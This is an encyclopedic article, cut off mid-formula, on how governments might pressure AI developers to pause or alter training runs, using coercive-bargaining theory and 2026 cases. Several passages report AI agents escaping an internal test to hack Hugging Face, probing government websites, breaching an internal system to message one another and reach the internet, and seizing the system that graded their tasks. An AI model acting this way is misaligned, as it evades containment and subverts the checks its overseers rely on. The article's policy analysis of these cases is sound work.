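# Government pressure on AI developers to halt or change a training run

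## Training runs and the ways a government can press a developer

A training run is one continuous, planned use of computing power to produce or improve a particular AI model. A government that judges a run dangerous may try to make the developer pause it, cancel it or carry it out differently. No government is publicly known to have forced a developer to halt a named run. The confrontations of 2026 that come closest are disputes over the release of finished models and the terms on which a customer may use them, and lawsuits that a US state and several private groups brought over training. Understanding such pressure requires borrowing from the theory of coercive bargaining, which scholars built for disputes between states. Its usual starting point is the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who distinguished taking what one wants from making someone else hand it over in *The Diplomacy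 of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966).

### The stages of a training run

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached, builds a model in stages. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which the model predicts what comes next in a very large body of text, code and other data. After each batch of data, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) to make its predictions slightly better. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program. A scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

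During reinforcement learning, a model often runs code and uses software tools, sometimes on machines that can reach the internet. OpenAI warned in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development may not yet have finished their safety training. A ban on release would come too late to prevent harm during training, which is one reason a government might care about the run itself.

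The main input is compute, the processing work that the chips perform. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, explain the two units in use: FLOP counts the calculations in a whole run, and FLOPS measures how many calculations a cluster of chips can perform each second. They note that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP as a first ceiling for a run and 10^20 FLOPS as a threshold for a cluster. The length of a run follows from simple division:

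duration = total FLOP ÷ (cluster FLOPS × share of that speed achieved in practice)

A cluster with a theoretical speed of 10^20 FLOPS, running at 40 per cent of that speed, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Frontier pretraining commonly takes weeks or months, and a developer can shorten it by using more chips. Reinforcement learning has no natural end point, and a developer can extend it as long as the scores keep improving.

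An outsider may not notice that a training run has begun. A government that learns of a month-long run in its third week has about a week to act. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) saw gaps in the US government's ability to detect AI threats. They recommended regularly interviewing employees of frontier companies and stationing auditors inside those companies, as resident inspectors are stationed at nuclear plants.

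An engineer with the right access can stop a training run in minutes, and so can the owner of the data centre, which is often a different company. The decision to abandon a costly run normally belongs to the chief executive and senior research managers, and ultimately to the board. Much more junior staff can have the authority to make narrower stops. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, reported that OpenAI had told staff to pause suspicious model behaviour within 30 minutes if they could not conclusively rule out malice.

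A halted run can usually resume because engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through training. A full checkpoint holds the weights, the training algorithm's working values and the position reached in the data. Developers save checkpoints routinely because chips in large clusters often fail, and a restart loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. A hold, which is a temporary halt with stated conditions for resuming, therefore delays the developer and leaves machines idle, but loses little finished work. Cancellation is harder to define, because a developer that keeps its last checkpoint can resume the run later. OpenAI restarted RL training on 1 October 2026, 11 days after voluntarily pausing it, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It changed the training so that the models had no internet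 access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

### Request, order, coercion and force

A government can press a developer simply by asking. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI agreed but said publicly that it did not want the arrangement to last.

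A government can also issue an order under existing law. Earlier that month the Commerce Department had ordered OpenAI's competitor Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the stated risk vague but complied, according to The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026). Both measures concerned access to finished models rather than training.

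Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening harm that they can avoid by complying. A government might threaten to end a developer's contracts or open an investigation unless the developer stops a training run. Legal orders also work partly through fear of a penalty, so the two overlap. In practice, they differ because a statute fixes in advance what officials may demand and what they may do about a refusal, and a judge can check both, while an official who makes threats outside any statute chooses both the demand and the harm.

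A request can also be hard to distinguish from a threat. OpenAI received its request just after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic had shown what the administration could do. Nobody has published evidence that the White House hinted at similar treatment for OpenAI. But even a polite request works as a threat if the recipient expects to suffer for refusing.

A government could forcibly stop a training run without the developer's consent by cutting power to the data centre or seizing the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to prepare a more orderly method, which they call a Compute Pause Button. It would consist of limits built into chips, licences for using them, and hardware that shuts down a large cluster when it passes a set threshold. They concede that not all of the mechanisms requiring hardware changes are ready for use. One of the co-authors belongs to PauseAI,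 a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

Schelling wrote that force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration", and he compared coercion to the hold a police officer uses to make an arrested man walk to jail on his own legs. Cutting the power ends a run, but it will not make researchers hand over copies of a checkpoint stored elsewhere or redesign the RL stage so that the model learns safer habits. A government that wants a run done differently needs the developer's staff to do the work, so it must rely on requests, orders and threats. Officials can also use the same instrument for either force or coercion. Cutting power to the cluster that hosts the run is force, while cutting power to the developer's customer services until it stops the run is coercion.

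### Deterrence and compellence

Coercion takes two forms, deterrence and compellence. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep the target from starting something, and compellence is a threat meant to make the target do something. Schelling coined the word compellence in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military practitioners, adopts a later definition by the political scientist Alexander Downes, under which making the target stop something it has already begun is also compellence. Schelling was a little more cautious, writing that a threat against something the opponent is already doing has "some of the character" of compellence, above all in its timing and in the question of who must move first. On either reading, a government practises deterrence when it forbids a developer to start a run and compellence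 when it demands a halt to a run in progress.

A government trying to deter a training run can announce its rule and wait, leaving the developer to make the provocative move. Once the run is under way, the government has to act, because the developer can carry on and get closer to a finished model each day.

A threat meant to make a developer halt or change a training run has to set a deadline, which deterrence does not need. As Schelling wrote, "Too little time, and compliance becomes impossible; too much time, and compliance becomes unnecessary." If a run has four weeks left, a developer given six weeks to comply can finish it before the deadline.

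A government imposes a deterrent penalty only if the target acts, so it never has to carry out a threat that works. A compellent penalty often has to begin before the target gives way and continue until it does, because starting the penalty may be the only way for the government to show that it is serious. The government must then be able to withstand the penalty's effects on itself for as long as it lasts. If it stops buying a developer's models to force a halt, for example, its own agencies go without those models in the meantime.

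Compliance is also more visible under compellence, when a government threatens a developer to make it stop a run, than under deterrence, when the threat is meant to keep a run from starting. A developer that never starts a run can say it had no such plans, but one that stops halfway after a public threat has plainly submitted, and its managers may resist for that reason alone. The developer also needs assurance that the harm will not follow if it complies. Every threat carries this promise, since "one more step and I shoot" only works if stopping means no shot. Under deterrence, each day without punishment is evidence that the promise holds, but under compellence the developer has to believe in advance that a second demand will not follow the first.

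Compellence, or pressuring someone to act, usually raises the question of how much action is enough. Schelling allowed that this question may not arise when the activity is discrete and well defined. A demand to stop a particular training run comes close to meeting that condition, while a demand to run it more safely leaves open how much safer it must be.

Biddle reports that Downes reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence between states succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time. The studies covered disputes between governments that could use military force, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often a government would succeed against a company subject to its own laws.

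A single project can move from one category to the other. When pretraining is over and RL has not begun, a demand not to start RL is deterrence, even if the developer has already spent months on the model. So is a demand not to resume a paused run. On 28 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Obeying such an order then would have meant not restarting training of the paused models.

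### Who might apply the pressure

The developer's own government has the most ways to apply pressure, since it can make requests, issue orders, make threats and, if necessary, send officers to the data centre. Sometimes the pressure comes from more than one part of the government. Gold noted that the June request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic from the Commerce Department, and that companies were unsure which agency was in charge. A developer in that position cannot be certain that complying with one office will satisfy the other.

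A regional government or a court has a narrower reach. Uthmeier's motion names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. It relies on a Florida consumer-protection law whose injunctions are "effective throughout the state". Tom's Hardware, in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, doubted that the order would have force beyond Florida. That would seriously limit the order if the training takes place elsewhere.

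Private plaintiffs can also ask a court to halt a training run, and if they win, the state will enforce their demand. In November 2026 four nonprofit organisations sued five frontier developers (Nagle 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). They asked a San Francisco court to suspend training and deployment of next-generation models until the companies prove that the technology is under human control, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*.

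A government usually cannot order a developer in another country to halt or change a training run. But it may control something the developer needs, such as a large market, chips, or the machines that make chips, and it can threaten to withhold it. A rival state that lacks this commercial leverage may threaten sabotage instead. Under a proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rival states would use such threats to deter one another's bids for AI dominance.

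### How a company differs from a state

Unlike the states in Schelling's examples, a company has no army and is subject to laws and courts, which expose it to government orders but also protect it. The News International's *AI legal battle* (2026) reports that a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in August 2026. The dispute was over terms of use. The judge found that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in retaliation for its public criticism during contract negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. An official who threatens a developer therefore needs a threat that will hold up in court as well as frighten the company.

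A dispute with the government can also worry a company's investors long before a judge rules. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* mentioned in June that OpenAI was considering delaying its initial public offering, reportedly because executives were worried about the stock market. This suggests that OpenAI had reasons to avoid a public dispute with Washington even if it expected to win, though it isn't evidence that government pressure led the company to consider a delay.

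The oddest difference is that the developer may itself want restraint. It may think the race dangerous and prefer that everyone halt, yet refuse to halt alone while its rivals catch up. After the Florida motion, an OpenAI spokesman said the company wanted policies covering "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Uthmeier's lawyers had already used such statements against the company, writing that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). Such statements are easy to make, and OpenAI had earlier tried and failed to move Florida's lawsuit to federal court. If they are sincere, however, a company that resists a demand made of it alone might resist much less if the government made the same demand of every developer.

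### Why the question became practical in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI disclosed in September that other agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer, and that it paused training for the second time in three months. Controls on release have no effect on internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. By September lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down, but President Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". The public attempts to stop training that autumn came from a state attorney general and private plaintiffs. The federal government has by far the strongest means of pressing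 a developer, but it had aimed its best-known interventions at release and terms of use.

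## When a developer gives way to a threat

A developer that receives a threat over a training run has to compare what it would lose by complying with what it would lose by refusing. Scholars of disputes between states start from the same comparison. According to George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (second edition, 1994), a threat should work when the target finds it believable and severe enough to make compliance the better course. Four quantities are enough to write the comparison down:

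- C is the cost of complying, which includes delay and ground lost to rivals.
- H is the harm that the government threatens.
- p is the chance that the developer will suffer H if it refuses.
- q is the chance that the developer will suffer H even if it complies.

All four are the developer's own estimates, and officials may see them quite differently. A developer that complies pays C for certain and still runs the risk q of suffering H, so its expected loss is C + qH. If it refuses, its expected loss is pH. It therefore complies if

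C + qH < pH

or, after rearranging,

C < (p − q)H

The term p − q measures how far compliance lowers the chance of punishment. If the developer expects the same treatment whatever it does, p − q is zero, and even an enormous threat gives it no reason to comply. A government therefore needs a believable promise not to punish a developer that complies, as well as a believable threat. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro call an attempt at coercion balanced when it contains both, and argue that it is less likely to succeed if either is missing.

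*The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford dissertation, draws on more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue the threats and military mobilisations that US presidents have used to compel foreign states since 1970. Its results cast doubt on several theories of coercion, including theories about assurances. But a developer, unlike a foreign state, stays within the government's reach after it complies, so it has more reason to worry about q.

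### A worked example

Suppose a government demands a six-week hold that would cost the developer $1.5 billion. The government threatens $10 billion of harm, perhaps through lost contracts. The developer puts the chance of punishment at 0.4 if it refuses and 0.1 if it complies. The right-hand side of the inequality is (0.4 − 0.1) × $10 billion, or $3 billion. That is more than the hold would cost, so the developer complies. The table shows how the choice changes with the numbers.

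| Demand | C | H | p | q | Expected loss from complying | Expected loss from refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week hold | $1.5bn | $10bn | 0.4 | 0.1 | $2.5bn | $4bn | Complies |
| Six-week hold, weaker assurance | $1.5bn | $10bn | 0.4 | 0.3 | $4.5bn | $4bn | Refuses |
| Cancellation | $20bn | $10bn | 0.4 | 0.1 | $21bn | $4bn | Refuses |
| Cancellation, punishment certain and assurance perfect | $20bn | $10bn | 1 | 0 | $20bn | $10bn | Refuses |

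When q rises to 0.3, the developer refuses the same hold under the same threat, because complying no longer reduces its risk enough. To make the developer comply, the government would have to bring q back below 0.25, raise p above 0.45, or threaten more than $15 billion of harm.

The government could also offer something in return for compliance. George and Simons note that an inducement can sometimes achieve what a threat alone cannot. With q at 0.3, a reliable benefit worth more than $500 million would make the developer comply. The government could provide a benefit other than money by imposing the same hold on the developer's rivals. The developer would then lose less ground to them, and C would fall.

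Cancellation is much harder to obtain. If cancelling would cost the developer $20 billion, a $10 billion threat is not enough even when punishment is certain. At the original values of p and q, the threat would have to exceed about $67 billion, and the developer might doubt that officials would carry out a threat that large.

The inequality describes the developer's choice only if the developer cares solely about its average loss and expects no further demands. A company that might not survive the punishment would probably give it more weight. The political scientist Barry Posen argued that giving in to a compellent threat invites more of them, as recounted in Sechser (2011), *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*. If the developer expects two more holds of the same length, giving way would cost $4.5 billion rather than $1.5 billion, so it refuses.

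### Why a deal can fail when it would suit both sides

Punishing a developer also hurts the government, which may lose the use of the company's models or spend years in court. If a fight would hurt both sides, both should prefer some settlement to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from this puzzle. Fearon argued that wars need more explanation than many historians had given. They had shown that each side expected to gain more than it lost, but a settlement on the same terms would have spared both sides the losses of war.

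A dispute over a hold shows why both sides usually prefer some deal to a fight. Suppose the government wants a 20-week hold and the developer wants none. Both think a fight would be equally likely to end in a 20-week hold or no hold, an average of ten weeks. Each also considers the fight itself as bad as conceding three weeks. The developer would then prefer any hold shorter than 13 weeks to fighting, and the government would prefer any hold longer than seven, so any length between seven and 13 weeks leaves both better off.

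Fearon argued that rational leaders fail to reach such deals mainly because they hide information from each other or cannot trust each other's promises. He also considered the explanation that some stakes cannot be divided, but found it less convincing.

The developer knows better than the government what a halt would cost it, while officials know better how far they will go. A developer that exaggerates this cost may persuade the government to ask for less, and officials who exaggerate their determination may get their way without having to act. If a developer says that a halt would ruin it, officials learn little, because a developer that could easily afford the halt might say the same. If officials dismiss every such claim, they will sooner or later threaten a company that is telling the truth. It will refuse, and they will have to punish it or back down. The two sides may also have different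 information about the danger. The developer sees the model's test results first and has a reason to play them down, while the government may have intelligence it is unwilling to share.

Even when both sides know all the facts, each may be unable to make promises the other believes. Fearon used this problem to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one before it becomes too strong. The rising state may promise restraint to avoid war, but it will have less reason to keep that promise once it is powerful. Similarly, a developer in the middle of a run might offer to accept strict limits on the finished model. But by the time the model is finished, it may be earning large revenues and government agencies may depend on it, so officials who doubt they could enforce the limits later have a reason to act now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on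 the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to rivalry between states and considers commitment problems the greater danger.

A developer may fear that officials who see one threat work will try another. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) describes its author's earlier model, in which this kind of fear produces deadlock. When a demand cannot be divided and both sides expect more conflict, each believes that a concession today will weaken it in the next dispute. The target then holds out even though sanctions hurt both sides.

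Fearon linked the problem of broken promises between states to anarchy, meaning the lack of an authority able to police their agreements. A developer and its own government are both subject to courts, so a settlement that a judge can enforce should be more trustworthy than a promise between rival states. This protection is incomplete because an agreement with one agency may not bind another, and a legislature can change the law.

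Some disputes seem to allow no compromise, such as Fearon's example of which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. Fearon doubted that many disputes are really like this, since the parties can usually trade one issue for another, make payments or take turns. Even when the dispute is over whether a training run goes ahead, the government and the developer can bargain over the length of a hold, the tests for resuming and the model's access to the internet during RL. Cancellation leaves less room for compromise, particularly if officials think the finished model would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

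Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are another kind of commitment problem. Two sides that cannot split a prize could still draw lots for it instead of fighting. Similarly, a government and a developer could let an independent panel decide whether a training run continues. This arrangement would fail only if one of them expected the loser to ignore the decision.

### Ultimatums and gradual pressure

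The political scientist Alexander George, who studied how governments have used threats, defined coercive diplomacy as backing a demand with threats, and at most a little force, to persuade an opponent to stop or undo something. He used the word blackmail for threats meant to make a victim give up something of value without resistance. The distinction depends on who is thought to have upset the status quo, so a developer whose training run broke no law might well call a demand to halt it blackmail.

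George described four variants of coercive diplomacy. An ultimatum combines a specific demand, a deadline and a threat of punishment. A tacit ultimatum conveys the same message without stating every part, for example through visible preparations to act. In the "gradual turning of the screw", the coercer announces that it will increase pressure step by step but sets no deadline. In the try-and-see approach, the coercer makes a demand, takes one limited step and waits for a response before deciding on another.

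Officials could tell a developer to halt a training run by Friday or lose all its government contracts. They could instead announce that they will cancel one contract each week until it halts, or send a warning letter and wait. The milder approaches make it easier for officials to back down without embarrassment, but the run continues in the meantime.

George and Simons list four dangers of ultimatums. The target may think the threat is a bluff, or may believe it but find submission too humiliating. It may strike first. Or it may comply only in part, hoping that the coercer will settle for less. During the crisis over Kuwait in 1990 and 1991, US officials worried that Iraq would announce a partial withdrawal, which would have weakened the pressure on Iraq while letting it keep some of its gains. A developer could likewise comply in part by pausing the named run and training a copy of its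 last checkpoint under another name. It could also strike first by asking a court to block the threatened penalty before the deadline.

The strength of a threat doesn't depend on how dramatic the coercer's opening move is. George, Hall and Simons (1971), in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, the first edition of the same book, contrasted two American efforts in South-East Asia. In Laos in 1961, President Kennedy did little more than order US advisers to put on their uniforms, but he conveyed a believable threat to intervene and asked the communist side only to stop its advance. In 1965 President Johnson bombed North Vietnam without setting a deadline or explicitly threatening worse. He was in effect asking its leaders to abandon a victory that seemed within reach. Kennedy got a ceasefire, while Johnson's attempt failed and turned into a long war of attrition. In the inequality, C was far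 higher for Johnson's demand.

### Conditions that favour the coercer

The 1971 edition identified eight conditions that favour the strongest form of coercive diplomacy. All eight were present in Laos and in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, while as many as six were weak or missing in Vietnam. George's *Forceful Persuasion* (1991) extended the comparison to seven cases. In the 1994 edition, George and Simons removed usable military options from the list because they had concluded that non-military pressure can also work. They added strong leadership and broadened domestic support to include support abroad.

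| Condition in the 1994 edition | What it would mean for a training run |
|---|---|
| Clear objective | Officials know whether they want a hold, a cancellation or a change in the training |
| Strong motivation | The government cares enough about the danger to bear the cost of punishing the developer |
| Asymmetry of motivation | The developer believes that the government wants a halt more than the developer wants to continue |
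| Sense of urgency | The developer believes that it must answer quickly |
| Strong leadership | Someone in government can set the policy and keep the agencies to it |
| Domestic and international support | Legislators, voters and friendly governments back the pressure |
| Fear of unacceptable escalation | The developer expects worse penalties than it is willing to bear |
| Clear terms of settlement | Both sides know exactly what would end the dispute |

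George and Simons thought that four of these mattered most: asymmetry of motivation, urgency, fear of escalation and clear terms. Only Laos and Cuba had all four, and none of the other five cases clearly had more than one. Fear of escalation corresponds to a high p or a large H, and clear terms help lower q. Asymmetry of motivation depends partly on C, because a target resists harder when it would lose more by complying. The inequality leaves out urgency because it treats the decision as a single moment, but in practice a developer can put off deciding until the run is over.

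A coercer can improve its position by limiting its demands. In the missile crisis, Kennedy demanded the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba but not the removal of Fidel Castro, and he offered concessions in return. In 1941, by contrast, the United States cut off Japan's oil while demanding that it leave China and give up its ambitions in the region. Japan's leaders preferred war to submission and attacked Pearl Harbor. A developer cannot go to war, but it too may fight harder if a demand appears to threaten its survival as a leading company.

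The list is more useful as a set of questions for officials than as a way of predicting results. It rests on seven American cases, of which George and Simons judged two clear successes, three clear failures and two ambiguous. The four main conditions were all present in both successes, so it is unclear from these cases which of them mattered. Three of the four are beliefs held by the target, which historians have to infer when they already know how the dispute ended. George and Simons said only that the conditions favour success.

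Not every condition has to be present for a threat to work. In June 2026 the US government got Anthropic and OpenAI to limit access to finished models, even though companies were unsure which agency was in charge. That confusion suggests that leadership was weak and the terms unclear. But the government wanted only those limits, and neither company had to abandon a model.

### How often threats succeed

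There is little research on compellence. Sechser searched political science journals from 1960 to 2006 and found 152 security articles with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title, but only four with "compellence" or "compellent". He named six major studies of compellence, including a 2003 volume by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin. Art argued that compellence arouses a target's passions more than deterrence does because it humiliates the target. Sechser also cites psychological research suggesting that people resist compellence because they are especially averse to losing what they already have. A developer that has put months of work into a training run may resist halting or changing it for the same reason.

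To give researchers better data, Sechser assembled 210 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. Each combined an explicit demand for a material change with a threat of military force. He included apparent bluffs because what looks like a bluff in hindsight may not have looked like one at the time. He left out threats with no stated demand, since a target might fail to comply simply because it misunderstood what was wanted. Few threats carried an explicit deadline, although Schelling had thought compellence needs one.

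Whether a threat succeeded can depend on how success is defined. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* reports that Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in a later book, counted a threat as successful if the target met the demands without the challenger having to use military force. They tested partial success separately. A government that demanded a six-week hold and got three weeks would have succeeded only on the partial measure.

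Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, found that compellence involving nuclear weapons succeeded 30 per cent of the time. Even the most destructive threat a state can make usually fails, and a low p may help explain why, since the target may doubt that the state would use nuclear weapons over the matter in dispute.

The best-known figures on economic sanctions come from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Drezner reports that they examined sanctions from 1900 to 1990 and judged 34 per cent successful, and 24 per cent of those imposed after 1973. Robert Pape reassessed their data and concluded that only 5 per cent of attempts had succeeded. Because these two readings of the same record differ so widely, no single percentage is a reliable measure of how well sanctions work. The severity of the threat seems to matter. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a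 study of foreign aid and sanctions, cites research by Navin Bapat and colleagues showing that threats to impose severe costs were far more effective than milder ones.

### Successes that leave no record

These rates may also be too low, because the most successful threats are the hardest to observe. Drezner explains why with a simple game in which a government threatens sanctions and the target either gives in or stands firm. If the target stands firm, the government must impose the sanctions or back down. If both sides are rational and fully informed, and the demand can be divided, a government never makes a threat it would not carry out, and a target that would give in under sanctions gives in as soon as it hears the threat. Every threat then succeeds, and no government imposes sanctions. In reality governments do impose them, but mostly on the targets least likely to give in.

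A study that counts only imposed sanctions suffers from a selection effect, because it leaves out the targets that gave in to the threat alone. Suppose governments make 100 threats and 50 targets give in at once. Governments sanction the other 50, and 12 of those then give in. A researcher who sees only the imposed sanctions finds 12 successes in 50, or 24 per cent, but the success rate across all 100 threats is 62 per cent.

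Only five of the 116 cases in the Hufbauer collection ended at the threat stage, and its compilers rated four of them complete successes. Drezner found a similar pattern when he compared two counts of Russian economic coercion over the same period. One listed five cases of imposed sanctions, 40 per cent of which succeeded. His own count also included threats, which raised the total to 39 cases and the success rate to 59 per cent.

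Drezner ran a larger test on disputes in which the United States had threatened sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental protection. These threats are easier to trace than threats over security, which governments often keep secret. He found that a significant number of the disputes ended before the United States imposed sanctions, and that these produced significantly larger concessions than the disputes in which it did impose them.

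Some hidden cases are failures because, as Drezner points out, a government may also keep a threat quiet to conceal that it backed down. If 20 more threats in the example above had ended that way, the true success rate would be 62 out of 120, or about 52 per cent. Governments also tend to choose their targets, and if they threaten mainly those they expect to give in, the success rate will overstate how well a threat would work against a more determined opponent.

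It is hard to judge how well threats work against AI developers, because a developer that halted a run after a private warning might present the decision as its own, and officials might let it. The lack of a public case in which a government forced a halt is therefore weak evidence that such threats fail, and it is no evidence that secret threats have worked.

### From states to companies

None of these success rates comes from threats against companies. Sechser's collection excludes threats against non-state actors, and the sanctions studies count measures against countries. Drezner's regulatory disputes come closest to a dispute over a training run, because military force was not an option and the United States was asking for changes in domestic rules. He argued that the absence of force makes little difference, since several earlier studies had found that military threats did not make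 sanctions more effective. But the targets in these disputes were still governments, which have their own laws and territory.

A developer can ask a court to remove the threatened harm, which lowers the chance that the developer will suffer it. If the developer expects a judge to step in, as one did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over terms of use, it may refuse a demand that it would otherwise obey out of fear.

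The theory also treats each side as a single decision-maker. Fearon set aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while others suffer the harm, though he thought such cases important in practice. In a company, the researchers and executives who would get the credit for a record-breaking model may not be the investors who would bear a penalty. Officials can exploit this difference by threatening individuals. Florida's motion against OpenAI, for example, names Sam Altman as well as the company.

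The government can also threaten someone other than the developer, such as the owner of a rented data centre. If the owner stopped a run, it would lose fees and might face a claim for breach of contract, but it would not lose the model's future profits. Its C is likely to be much smaller than the developer's, so a threat too weak to move the developer might still make the owner switch off the machines.

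## Writing a clear and limited demand

George sorted coercive demands by how much they require of the target. The mildest demand is for the target to stop short of its goal, a stronger one is for it to undo what it has already done, and the most ambitious is for a change in its government or the nature of its regime. He expected resistance to grow with each step, because the target has more to lose.

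Kennedy's demand over Laos was the mildest kind, since the communist side only had to halt its advance. The Reagan administration tried the most ambitious kind against Nicaragua in the 1980s. It first demanded that the Sandinista government stop sending arms to rebels in El Salvador, but later wanted the Sandinistas out of power or their system of rule transformed. It backed an armed rebellion and cut off trade, yet the Sandinistas governed until they lost an election in 1990. George and Simons counted this as one of their two ambiguous cases. The Sandinistas had little reason to stop the arms shipments if the administration would keep trying to remove them from power.

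A demand to halt a training run before it finishes is in the mildest grade, and a demand to delete its checkpoints is in the middle one. Telling the company to replace its chief executive, or to give an outsider a permanent veto over what it trains, would be something like demanding a change of regime. Each step up raises C, the cost of complying.

Vagueness does its damage elsewhere in the inequality, by raising q, the chance of punishment after compliance. Suppose a developer obeys a demand as it understands it. Let m be the chance that officials read the demand differently and treat the developer as having refused. Its chance of punishment after complying is then

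q′ = (1 − m)q + mp

and the gap between refusing and complying shrinks to

p − q′ = (1 − m)(p − q)

In the earlier example, the developer accepted a six-week hold because (p − q)H was $3 billion and the hold cost $1.5 billion. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance of a misunderstanding, (p − q)H falls to $1.5 billion and the developer no longer gains by complying. Officials could restore the pressure by doubling the threat, but rewriting the demand is easier.

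### The five parts of a demand

A usable demand identifies the run, the act that must stop or change, the deadline, the proof that officials will accept, and the event that ends the hold. A short text can contain all five:

> By 6 p.m. on Friday, the developer must stop reinforcement learning on the model it calls R-17, and on any model trained from R-17's checkpoints, wherever the tasks let the model send data outside the training cluster. By noon on Saturday, it must give the agency's examiner the cluster's job records since Thursday. The hold ends when the examiner confirms that a 72-hour test has found no route from the training machines to the internet. It also ends after 14 days unless the agency has by then given written reasons for extending it.

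R-17 is an invented name, and a real demand would use whatever label the developer's engineers use. The job records are the cluster scheduling software's log of which programs ran on which chips. They would show whether the named job stopped, though an examiner would need other evidence to rule out a copy running elsewhere. The deadline is short because engineers can stop a run in minutes, and a later deadline would only give the model more time online. Meanwhile, the developer may keep its machines in use by continuing pretraining, as well as RL on tasks that stay inside the cluster.

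The terms for ending the hold are the hardest part of the demand to write. If a hold lasts until officials are "satisfied", the developer cannot tell what would satisfy them, and a new official may want more than the last one did. A test that either side can repeat removes much of that doubt, but the developer may pass it while some other danger remains. With an expiry date, a slow agency could lose a hold that it still needs.

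### From isolating a run to deleting the weights

Officials worried about a training run can ask for a wide range of changes. The table lists seven, roughly in order of how much they would burden the developer.

| Demand | Main cost to the developer | Danger that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the run from the internet | Engineering work, and the loss of tasks that need live websites | The model may attack the company's internal systems |
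| Remove a task environment or dataset | Weaker skills in one area | The model keeps what it has already learned |
| Pause RL with tool use | Delay to the skills a model needs to act as an agent | Pretraining of a more capable model continues |
| Hold at a checkpoint for testing | Delay to the whole run, with machines idle or reassigned | The tests may miss the problem |
| Cap computing power | A weaker finished model | Better methods get more from the same computing power |
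| Cancel the run | The model and most of the money spent on it | A saved checkpoint makes a restart possible |
| Delete the weights | The model, with no chance of resuming | The staff still know how to train another |

The order can change with the details. A two-day hold disrupts a run less than permanently removing all programming tasks, and a cap above what the developer planned to use doesn't disrupt it at all. Deleting the weights in the first week of pretraining destroys far less work than deleting them in the last.

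OpenAI has adopted some of the less disruptive changes without an order. After the Hugging Face attack, it set up more isolated testing environments, tightened restrictions on internet access and added monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In September it went further and paused "all training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as Tom's Hardware reported. It resumed RL training on 1 October without internet access, in effect moving from the third row of the table back to the first. OpenAI chose how far these measures went and when they ended. They show that a leading developer can tolerate such disruption for a short time, but it might still resist the same measures if an official imposed them.

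The second row could have applied to OpenAI too. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) summarises Florida's account, in court papers, of the Hugging Face attack. According to Florida, OpenAI had been training models since May to keep trying to complete a task even when there was no legitimate way to do so. During this training, groups of agents broke into an internal administrative program called Artifactory, used it to exchange messages and eventually reached the internet. A government that accepted this account could have told OpenAI to remove tasks with no legitimate solution, or to stop rewarding persistence on them.

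The same papers show the limits of a narrow demand. They describe a later group of agents that hacked into OpenAI itself and took control of the system that assigned and graded other agents' tasks. Closing the routes to the internet would not have prevented that, so officials who ask for the least disruptive change have to be fairly sure they have found the cause.

A cap needs a unit of measurement. Computing power is the easiest quantity to count, but it is an indirect measure of what a model can do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, which it processes in short pieces called tokens. For a text of N tokens,

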